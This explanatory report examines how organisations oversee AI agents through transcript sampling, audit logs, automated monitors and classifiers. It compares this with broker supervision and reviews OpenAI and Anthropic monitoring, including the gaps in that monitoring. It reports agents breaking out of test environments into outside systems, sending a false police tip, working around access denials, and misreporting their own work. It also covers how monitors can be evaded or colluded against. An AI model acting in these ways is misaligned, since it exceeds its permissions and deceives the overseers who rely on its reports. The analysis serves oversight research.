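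Under the notice, firms can read a random percentage of messages, search for words and phrases that suggest trouble, or do both. There is no minimum percentage, but the amount has to be reasonable for the firm's size, business and customers. Firms don't have to read the same share of everyone's messages, and someone with a disciplinary history may warrant more. A search for the word "guarantee" would flag every email with a disclaimer that the firm guarantees nothing, and a broker can avoid a word search by using other words. FINRA therefore advises firms that don't trust their word lists to add a random sample.

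The current rule, FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, took effect in December 2014. Firms can still decide, based on risk, how much ordinary correspondence to review, but their procedures must pick out messages about certain subjects, such as customer complaints and instructions about funds. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review", and firms must record who did each review, which message they reviewed, when, and what they did about any significant problem.

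Sampling is only part of this system. Every broker also has an assigned supervisor, who is responsible for the broker's activities and can get to know the work. Brokers must attend a compliance meeting or interview at least once a year. Unless a firm is too small to avoid it, supervisors can't report to the people they supervise or have their pay set by them. Firms must also inspect their offices periodically, generally using inspectors who don't work there or report to anyone who does. A company that only reads 2% of its agents' transcripts has copied the sampling, which is the easiest part to copy, but not the assigned supervisors or the inspections by outsiders.

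These rules show what a regulator considers reasonable, but not how much misconduct firms catch. Sampling presumably also deters brokers, who know that somebody may read any message and that they could lose their jobs for misconduct. It is unclear whether the prospect of a review would similarly deter an agent.

Brokerage firms are starting to use agents themselves. FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) has a new section on generative AI. The law firm Debevoise writes in its summary, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), that the report discusses the risks of AI agents for the first time and repeats that the rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

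### What the operator would have seen

A reviewer usually reads a sampled run after it has finished, when any damage may be permanent. For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight must happen while the agent is working. But many operators also check afterward, and they still have information that a sample leaves out.

A person overseeing one agent sees its actions in order. Suppose that on Monday a user lets an agent delete duplicate files from one folder, and on Thursday the agent deletes files from a different folder, citing the user's permission. Each run looks fine on its own. If a company reads a random 2% of runs, the chance that it picks both is 1 in 2,500, and even then the two transcripts might go to different reviewers. The company could sample whole weeks of an agent's work instead of single runs, but the same amount of reading would cover far fewer agents.

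An operator may also notice that her agent is slowly getting worse. In the example fleet of 500 agents, each agent does 600 runs in 30 days, and reviewers read about 12 of them. Suppose one agent used to make small mistakes in 2% of its runs and now makes them in 10%. There is still a 28% chance that the 12 transcripts contain no mistakes, and if one does contain a mistake, that could easily have happened at the old rate. The change in this one agent raises the fleet's average mistake rate by less than 0.02 percentage points. The architect would see five times as many mistakes in her own inbox, although people get used to gradual change, and she might have stopped checking by then.

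Reviewers who don't know what the operator meant can't make up for it as easily by reading more transcripts. The figure of 60,000 transcripts is based on reviewers having a 50% chance of recognizing each bad run. But they might always recognize half of the kinds of bad run and never recognize the other half. They could then read every transcript the company has and still miss every failure in that other half. The archived planning bulletin is probably one of the failures they would miss.

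A transcript can even lead reviewers to pass a run that should fail, if they rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Khurdi found that in 12 of 16 runs of one task, Llama 3.3 70B made a change that required approval and then wrote that it had refused to make it.

### One bad run in 500 days

The architect also has trouble judging how often rare failures happen. If her agent does 20 runs a day and goes badly wrong once in 10,000 runs, she will see a bad run about once every 500 days. In a year of 250 working days, she has only a 39% chance of seeing one. She may decide that the agent is dangerous if a bad run comes in her first month, or that it never fails if two years pass without one. She has too little evidence for either view. By the rule of three, 500 days without a bad run would show only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000.

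During the same 500 days, the company's reviewers read 100,000 transcripts. If they recognize every bad run they read, they find about ten, enough to estimate the rate of bad runs at between 0.5 and 1.8 per 10,000. They can also see whether the ten share a model or a task, which nobody could learn from one incident.

The company can act long before that. Its reviewers find their first bad run after 50 days on average, and a customer may well complain sooner. The company can then change the instructions of every agent that does similar work. If the same 500 agents belonged to 500 separate people who never shared what they learned, each person would need to discover the problem alone. However, the company has about 50 bad runs before its reviewers find the first.

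The organization can also test the correction without waiting for the failure to recur. Once reviewers know which task went wrong, engineers can repeat it in a test copy of the system. If the task used to cause damage 16% of the time, 18 clean repetitions are fairly good evidence that the correction helped. The architect could do the same, but only after she had met the failure herself. To show from her agent's ordinary work that the failure rate had fallen below 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 clean runs, which would take 1,500 working days, or six years.

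## What an audit log keeps and what it leaves out

Reviewers pick a sample of runs before they know which ones will matter. If a customer complains in June about a refund from March, probably nobody has read the run that handled it. The architect might remember roughly what her agent did in March, but the company has to look it up in an audit log, a lasting record of who or what took each action, when, and under whose authority.

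### Four records of one task

Suppose the architect's agent archives 214 messages. The transcript contains the whole run, from her request to the last step. The audit log has an entry for the change to her mailbox. Performance telemetry, the measurements engineers use to keep software fast and affordable, shows that the task took 41 seconds, used 18,000 tokens and produced no errors. The agent also sends her a summary saying it has tidied her inbox.

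Telemetry is little help in judging whether the agent should have archived anything, because a run that archives the wrong 214 messages can be as fast as one that archives the right ones, and finish without technical errors. The summary is more relevant, but it may be unreliable because the agent wrote it. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported the tests as converted. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. If office agents were equally unreliable, a company with 10,000 runs a day would get about 200 badly misleading summaries daily.

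An audit log avoids this problem only if something other than the agent writes it. The best source is usually the system the agent acted on. If the agent writes a small script to archive the messages, the agent's own software may record a single command, while the mail server records 214 changes.

### What a useful entry contains

The table shows what the entry for that Tuesday could contain.

| Field | Example | What a reviewer can learn from it |
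| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent and version | The mail agent, with the versions of its model, instructions and memory | Which other agents might do the same |
| Person it acts for | The architect | Whom to ask |
| Permission used | Right to read and move mail, granted May 3 | Whether the agent was allowed to do this, and what to revoke |
| Action | Archive | What kind of change it made |
| Target | ID numbers of 214 messages | Which messages to restore |
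| Result | Mail server confirmed all 214 | Whether the action worked |
| Time | 14:06:31 to 14:07:12 | What happened just before and after |
| Protection against alteration | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Whether somebody has changed the log since |

Most of this is normal for any computer system. SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for each record to show what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. Agents mainly complicate the first three rows of the table.

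The version recorded in the log has to cover more than the model, including the agent's memory. A reviewer who wants to know why the architect's agent treated the planning bulletin differently in March and April needs to know that its memory changed in between.

An audit log can easily fail to show what part a person played in an action. Many agents sign in with their user's account. When the architect's agent does this, the mail server records only that the architect archived 214 messages, and nobody can tell later whether she did it herself. Agents also pass work to other agents, and they may not pass on the name of the person who wanted it done.

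In the PocketOS case, the agent had permission to log in because its token was valid, so a log entry that recorded only a successful login would have looked fine. The entry would have had to name the token to show that it was meant for managing web domains.

One way to protect a log is a hash chain, in which each new entry includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of text, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different one. If someone later alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later hash, and an outsider who kept a copy of a recent one could still catch them. The chain can't reveal an action that the software never logged, or an entry that was false from the start.

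OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, is developing common names for telemetry data so that tools from different makers can read each other's records. Its conventions for generative AI include fields for the agent's name, the model, the tool called and the number of tokens. By default they leave out the text of instructions and responses, which may be sensitive. A company can choose to record that text, but if it keeps the default, it may know which tools its agents used but have no record of what anyone asked for.

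Work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on how organizations could identify agents, control their access and link their actions to a person's authorization. NIST asked for comments on the paper, which set no standard.

### The same entry on a good day and a bad day

Even if every field is correct, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether the 214 messages are a problem. The entry would be the same whether the architect asked her agent to archive all newsletters more than a year old and it did so, or she asked it to suggest what to archive and wait for her answer, as Summer Yue did, and it went ahead without her.

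The company could solve part of this by linking each entry to the request behind it. The reviewer would then see that she had asked only for suggestions. But if she had instead typed "archive the newsletters" and one of the 214 messages was the planning bulletin, the request, the permission and the action would all match, and only someone who knew about the permit would see anything wrong.

The entry is still useful once she notices that the bulletin is missing. Because it lists the messages and not only their number, she can restore the bulletin in a few seconds without going through the other 213.

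### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules about logs, but they don't apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of the Act's duties cover only "high-risk" systems. An agent that screens job applications would generally count as high-risk, while the architect's mail agent would not.

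Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It sets minimum contents for the logs only for certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Other laws can set a different period.

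Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A well-trained person could meet those requirements on their first day with an agent. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates, but none of the four articles specifies how much of the log anyone has to read.

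These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The EU has delayed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. As of December 2026, no company has to keep agent logs under these articles. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the oversight rules suit agents, because people build agents to work largely on their own.

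### Records that nobody had read

NIST's catalog treats producing records and reviewing them as separate controls. Anthropic's 2026 disclosures show how large the gap between producing and reviewing records can be. The intrusions and the false police tip it disclosed all happened in tests, not in customers' use of its products.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and had found three incidents by the next day. In these incidents, the earliest from April, Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems. The instructions stated that the models were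 in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organizations at first, and neither of those two had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic had held evidence of the earliest intrusion for about three months, and its staff found it within about a day once they looked. A small random sample would probably have missed all three incidents, which involved only six of the 141,006 runs. A 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterward.

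In a letter of September 2, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. He also complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs he had requested, so nobody outside the company could check its assurance that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incidents. He added that, by OpenAI's own account, one of its teams saw its models' unauthorized communication in late May, but nobody escalated it. Someone did read OpenAI's records, then, but either didn't see what they meant or couldn't get anyone else to act.

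Anthropic's July search was also incomplete. To save time, the company had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

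Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity and records from training. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. At five minutes per transcript, one person working full time would need about 383 years to read the flagged ones. Five minutes would be far too little for the runs that mattered, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours each.

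The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's duty to report an incident begins only when it knows about the incident, and that finding out can be very expensive. Few companies could run such a search. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after six months, the minimum in the AI Act, the January records would have been gone by the end of July, before anyone found the incident. The Act's logging duties aren't in force and might not cover such tests anyway, but six months seems short for failures that nobody notices when they happen.

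The police tip took less time to find, but it was a simpler event. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it came to one about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted an invented tip through the police department's form. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. Police systems had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the center that vets tips, but the department still called the delay "unacceptable".

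This case has the same difficulty as the 214 messages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's explanation in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A reviewer who saw only a log entry for a submitted form would have thought it was part of the task. The submission was serious because of what the form was for. The police had even less information than that reviewer, because the message was written as though it came from a person who might have seen something.

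It is unclear whether the search of 481 million transcripts included this one. Even if it did, the search was for intrusions, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the tip and several other unintended actions as significantly less severe. A search finds what its designers thought to look for, so a company can search all its records for one kind of failure and learn very little about another.

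By the end of August, Anthropic had added an automated monitor that can block an attempt to escape a test environment, end the task and alert a person. It had also extended its later reviews to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It asked outside testers to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to state what is off limits. After the police tip, it shut down the testing process responsible and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

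Anthropic now wants testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. This also makes the transcript easier to review. If a model goes online after being told not to, the reviewer can see at once that it broke a rule. When the model has instead been told, falsely, that it has no access, the reviewer has to work out how the model interpreted that statement.

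### Why the agent did it

Reviewers can usually tell what an agent did more easily than why it did it. Passi and Singh find that users often can't determine from the records why an agent chose a tool, relaxed a limit or changed its plan halfway through. The relevant details may be spread across the plan, the tool calls, the agent's memory and the text in its context at the time.

Sometimes the records don't even show that anything needs explaining. In the lab where an agent used one fly to represent the group, another task was to work out from video when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The agent had to line up the leg's speed with a second file that showed when the fly was walking. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame. The code would still run without errors,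 the graph would look plausible, and an audit log would show a series of successful steps.

The lead researcher, Ryo, quickly checks whether an analysis still matches a walking fly by plotting the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate. The plot can reveal a serious error early on, but it might not catch a shift of one frame. He knows to make this check because he knows how flies walk. A reviewer who didn't know that would not have learned to make the check from a log, however detailed.

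The lab also argued about how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. Detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the task, as the project's supervisor put it, so that the agent would get credit for the scientists' thinking. Similarly, if the log contains a strange choice of method but not the instructions, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent made that choice or somebody told it to.

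An agent's explanation of its own actions can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. In July, Anthropic described the three intrusions as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgment and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, admitted possible harm more readily when investigators told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

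Investigators learned more by rerunning the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changing the information the models saw. When they gave Claude Opus 4.7 more clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, its behavior hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation was not the main reason for what it did.

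Investigators can rerun an agent in the same situation with one fact changed, which they can't do with a human employee, so in this respect an agent's reasons are easier to investigate than a person's. But the method requires the full transcript and access to the same model. It also took a team of specialists weeks to study a handful of runs this way, and no company will do that for 214 archived messages.

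### What an operator can't do from memory

Despite these gaps, one clear advantage a log has over a person who knows the agent is that it doesn't fade. In August, Anthropic's staff could read what a model had done in January, step by step. The architect would struggle to remember a single afternoon from seven months earlier, and her memory would probably be colored by how well the agent had behaved since.

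People can also search a log across runs and agents. A search for one agent's deletions would list the files it deleted with permission on Monday alongside those it deleted on Thursday, while a random sample would almost never include both. If Thursday's deletion turned out to be a mistake, the company could run the same search for its other 499 agents within hours. An operator who knows one agent well could not do this, and if the company asked all 500 operators instead, each would have to remember correctly and be willing to answer.

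People's willingness to report bad news matters because they may have reasons to hide it, as the loan officers in Argentina did. If the log is complete and a manager can't edit it, someone else can find her agents' failures without her help.

That works only if the other person can get the log. Passi and Singh advise organizations to require three things before adopting an agent: access to the relevant records, a right to independent assessment, and clear rules on how long the supplier keeps data and what it must disclose. Otherwise they may have to rely on the supplier's goodwill after something goes wrong, which was Casar's complaint.

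Anthropic has given METR wide access for an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred, which matters because the company's first search missed some. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR, so METR's investigators can ask the people who ran the tests about things that no transcript recorded.

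## Automated monitors that read every run

An audit log is useful once somebody has a question about the past. A company can also have an automated monitor read every run soon after it ends, before anyone has complained. The monitor is a model or program that flags suspicious runs for people. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) states that such monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that AI developers use internally, and that developers often build them from their own models.

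### From transcript to alert

In March 2026, OpenAI described the monitor that watches its employees' coding agents. It ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's language models (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The monitor receives the whole conversation, including the user's messages, the agent's written reasoning, the commands it ran and their output. It looks for behavior that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules, and assigns any it finds a category and severity level. People see only the runs that look like a problem, which also protects other employees' privacy.

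Grading requires written rules, which Zhang's team at the research lab Transluce wrote with a model's help for its study of coding agents. The researchers gave the model a rough description of the behavior and some annotated transcripts. It drafted a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples, which they corrected by hand. A separately prompted model, the judge, then decided for each transcript whether the behavior occurred, whether that was a close call, and whether it was severe. Behavior counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences.

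Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent deletes the test and reports that all tests pass. The judge can detect the mismatch by comparing the request, the deletion and the report. It might grade this as minor if the user still has to approve the change, but as severe if the agent has already released the code.

OpenAI's monitor finishes reviewing each session, and sends any serious case to people, within 30 minutes of the session's end. Over five months, it read tens of millions of runs, or 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is for behavior such as coherent scheming. The moderate alerts came to six or seven a day, few enough for a small team to read properly. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, that is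 about one alert in every 20,000 runs.

One alert concerned an agent that got an "Access is denied" message and tried several ways around it before switching to an approach that respected the limit. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the workarounds. Rewording the instructions made similar incidents rarer but didn't end them.

Even a review within thirty minutes would have come too late at PocketOS, where the agent acted in nine seconds. People also have to act on an alert. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

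### A thousand flags for nine bad runs

Suppose a monitor reads a million runs, 10 of which are bad. It flags nine of the bad runs (90%) and about 1,000 of the harmless ones (0.1%). Fewer than one in 100 of the flags is real. At 10 minutes each, reviewing all 1,009 or so would take one person about 168 hours, or a month of work.

In general, if a share p of runs is bad, and the monitor flags a share d of the bad runs and a share f of the harmless ones, then the share of flags that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When p is very small, false alarms far outnumber real cases. Catching every bad run would add only one real case to the nine, while halving the false-alarm rate would save the reviewers almost half their time.

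The table shows what the same monitor would produce from a million runs if bad runs were more common. The first two rates come from Zhang's study, where agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of coding sessions in a public collection and 0.1% of sessions in Transluce's own traffic.

| Share of runs that are bad | Bad runs flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
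| 1.8% | 16,200 | 982 | 94% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |

A company that tests a monitor on transcripts full of failures may therefore find that it performs much worse than expected on everyday work.

Reviewing the monitor's flags is still far better than sampling. If the reviewers picked 1,009 of the million runs at random, they would have about a 1% chance of finding even one bad run. But when they review the flags, they still have to recognize the nine real cases among the false alarms. If they recognize two thirds, the company finds six of its 10 bad runs. They may also become complacent after dismissing a hundred flags in a row. The operator could probably dismiss many of the false alarms in seconds, because she would remember asking for whatever looked odd.

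### Why employee reports are a weak test

The 90% detection rate above is invented. In March, OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how many bad runs its own monitor missed in everyday use. It did say that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, and had found others too.

Checking a monitor against employee reports probably overestimates its detection rate, because the reports aren't a random sample of bad runs. People report what they notice, and whatever is obvious to a person is probably also easy for a monitor to detect. Suppose there are 100 bad runs. Employees report the 10 most obvious, and the monitor flags those 10 and 20 others. It has caught every reported run but missed 70 of the 100. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few reports. Even if the monitor flagged all of 20 reported runs, that would be consistent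 with it missing 14% of the obvious cases.

OpenAI also tested the monitor on an agent that tries to sabotage code changes, and the monitor performed perfectly. The company says this test is easier than real use in several respects.

A critic asked one of the monitor's developers how OpenAI checked it against behavior designed to escape notice. The developer replied that a model would first have to plan this, and that the monitor should catch current models while they were still considering it, because their written reasoning is easy to follow and they seem unable to control that reasoning. The developer added that OpenAI gave high priority to testing the monitor against deliberate attempts to evade it.

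Another critic objected to using the latest model to monitor itself, since a scheming model might choose not to report other instances of itself. The developer agreed that this was a concern and that OpenAI needed to look for collusion and measure it. But the developer still favored the most powerful models as monitors, partly because the misbehavior OpenAI had seen mostly came from models fixating on completing the task or appearing to complete it. In practice, several monitors read each run, including some built on older models.

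An extra monitor helps only if it catches bad runs that the others miss. If two monitors each miss 10% of bad runs independently, only 1% get past both. A monitor can also share an agent's mistake without any collusion. If the architect's agent mistakes the planning bulletin for a newsletter, a monitor built on the same model may well make the same mistake.

### What OpenAI has published since

In July, limited internal use of a model trained for long-running work revealed kinds of failure that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. In August, after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed wider monitoring of written reasoning among its new safeguards.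 In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of misaligned or otherwise concerning behavior from the previous six months.

The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI for three weeks in July and August. They estimated that 99.2% of traffic from OpenAI's internal Codex coding agents was eligible for monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). For all internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, the estimate was only 75% to 94% (Claims Journal, 2026, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*).

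The lower range doesn't contradict the 99.9% from March, because that figure covered only coding agents. But a monitor that detects 90% of the bad runs it reads, and reads 75% to 94% of all runs, would detect only about 68% to 85% of all bad runs, assuming bad runs are equally common among those it doesn't read. The researchers also found flaws in the system. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

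A week after those findings, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a system with more layers. It has probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews runs, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI now also evaluates the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic. Both the evaluations and the audits can be better tests than employee reports. In a simulated attack, the testers know what the monitor should have found, so they can count what it missed. An audit can find failures that no employee noticed, as long as the auditors also read runs that nobody has flagged.

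### METR's review of Anthropic

A company's monitoring is hard to judge from what the company publishes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, describes monitors that read internal runs afterward and measures that can block an action beforehand. It argues that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (acting against what their makers intend) was low. In October, METR published a review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

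Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

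This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of the report, so METR didn't test the monitors itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the text, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Readers outside the company can't see the examples, so they have to rely on METR's judgment of how much those examples matter, instead of Anthropic's.

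### Reading internal activity

OpenAI's defense of its monitor in March depended on agents writing down what they were thinking, which has become less safe to assume. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

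One response is to read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognize a pattern in those numbers. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting credit for a task by cheating). Goodfire built probes that pick up this signal in real time, so a monitor could detect the cheating even if the agent never wrote about it.

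Anthropic is also working on translating a model's internal activity into text, and it already runs monitors based on such tools. But in December, its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, cautioned that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense. For now, they can supplement a monitor that reads transcripts.

Even a reliable probe for cheating would probably miss honest mistakes. When the architect's agent archives the planning bulletin, it is handling a message that looks like a newsletter as it would any newsletter, so its activations may contain nothing unusual for the probe to detect.

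### A classifier in place of the user's approval

Anthropic built auto mode for Claude Code to reduce the number of permission prompts, nearly all of which users accept. A classifier decides whether to allow an action before the agent takes it, while OpenAI's monitor reads sessions after they end.

Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a check by the classifier, and also edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes later. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it. The classifier has two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can look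 for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user to step in.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, from 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

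The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The classifier judges each action separately, so even a 0.4% false alarm rate adds up over a run. If false alarms are independent, a run of 66 actions has about a 23% chance of at least one. The agent usually only has to make one more attempt after a false alarm, but it would be a nuisance if a person had to deal with each one.

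The 17% miss rate is the most informative figure, though it comes from only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In the 52 cases, the agent was trying to help and went further than the user wanted. An employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterward, so the test, like OpenAI's comparison with employee reports, leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

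Anthropic considers the classifier a large improvement for people who had switched off all permission prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who was carefully checking every action. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode when the stakes are high.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes. The classifier accepted this as consent for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user herself would have known at once what she meant. In other cases, the user had approved something similar before. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every rewrite did more harm than good.

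### What the user never wrote

A monitor has to infer the user's intent from the conversation. This works when the user has said what she wants, and a monitor may apply her instructions more consistently than she would when busy. But the architect never told her agent about the permit, so a monitor would have no more reason than a human reviewer to question the archived bulletin.

Sometimes the user supplies the missing information later. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can use users' responses to find failures that nobody had thought to look for. If the architect writes "put the bulletin back", a monitor can tell that archiving it was a mistake. The monitor then relies on her familiarity with the work and has to wait until she notices the mistake. An agent that files documents overnight may never get such a reply if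 no particular person reads the results.

Intent can also get lost when one agent gives work to another, because the first agent's instructions look like a user's orders in the second agent's transcript. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at the moment of delegation, when the classifier can still compare the task with what the person asked for.

Giving the monitor an agent's history might help with some of this. The architect's correction is in the agent's memory file, so a monitor with that file could detect the agent archiving the bulletin a second time, though the file would not have helped the first time. A monitor with a record that the agent normally sorts about sixty messages might also examine a run more closely when the agent archived 214.

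The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of how much information the auto mode classifier should be given. The final version receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not what the agent wrote or what its tools returned. When Anthropic added those, the classifier did worse on actions that went too far. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and lets the agent's own account influence the decision more. Including the user's messages mainly prevented false alarms. With only the actions as input, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly requested.

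OpenAI gives its monitor everything, including the agent's reasoning. The two systems do different jobs, so both companies may have chosen well.

Anthropic varied how much of one session the classifier saw, which is much less than months of an agent's work. The results still give some reason for caution about showing a monitor more history. The classifier had already mistaken one earlier approval for permission, and a year of transcripts would contain hundreds of approvals it could misread. It might then make the same mistakes as an operator who has seen too many clean runs. A company could test this by running one monitor twice on the same runs, with and without each agent's memory and past corrections, and comparing the misses and false alarms. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

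## Whether familiarity can be replaced

Suppose the architect takes a job in another city, and her colleague Tomas takes over her agent. The agent is unchanged, with the same model, instructions and memory files, and Tomas gets a complete log of the past year, including every transcript. He is also a landscape architect and has run OpenClaw for years, so he has the expertise and the practice, but he hasn't spent the year with this agent.

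On his first day, he can stop the agent, look up what it did in March, and read in its memory files that the planning bulletin isn't a newsletter. If he searches the transcripts for her corrections, he can make a better list of the agent's past mistakes than she could have given him from memory.

But he can't read the whole log. At 20 runs a day, 250 working days make 5,000 runs, and five minutes on each would take him more than ten weeks of full-time work. If she corrected 40 runs, the log doesn't show which of the other 4,960 she read and approved and which she never opened. So he doesn't know which checks she had dropped, or whether she had a good reason. He also doesn't know what the office is waiting for this week, unless somebody wrote it down.

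He can fix some of this in a minute by calling her, if she answers. Other things will take him as long to learn as they took her. An error the agent makes in one run out of 200 will come up about every ten working days, but an error it makes in one run out of 5,000 will come up only about once a year, and he may not recognize it when it does.

### The same clinic with a different doctor

US military families were in a similar position when their doctors left for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. *The Value of Specific Knowledge* (Schwab, 2023) used these deployments to estimate what patients lose when a particular doctor leaves. The patients generally kept the same clinic, electronic record and insurance. The armed services didn't choose which doctors to deploy by the quality of their care, so the departures were close to random from the patients' point of view.

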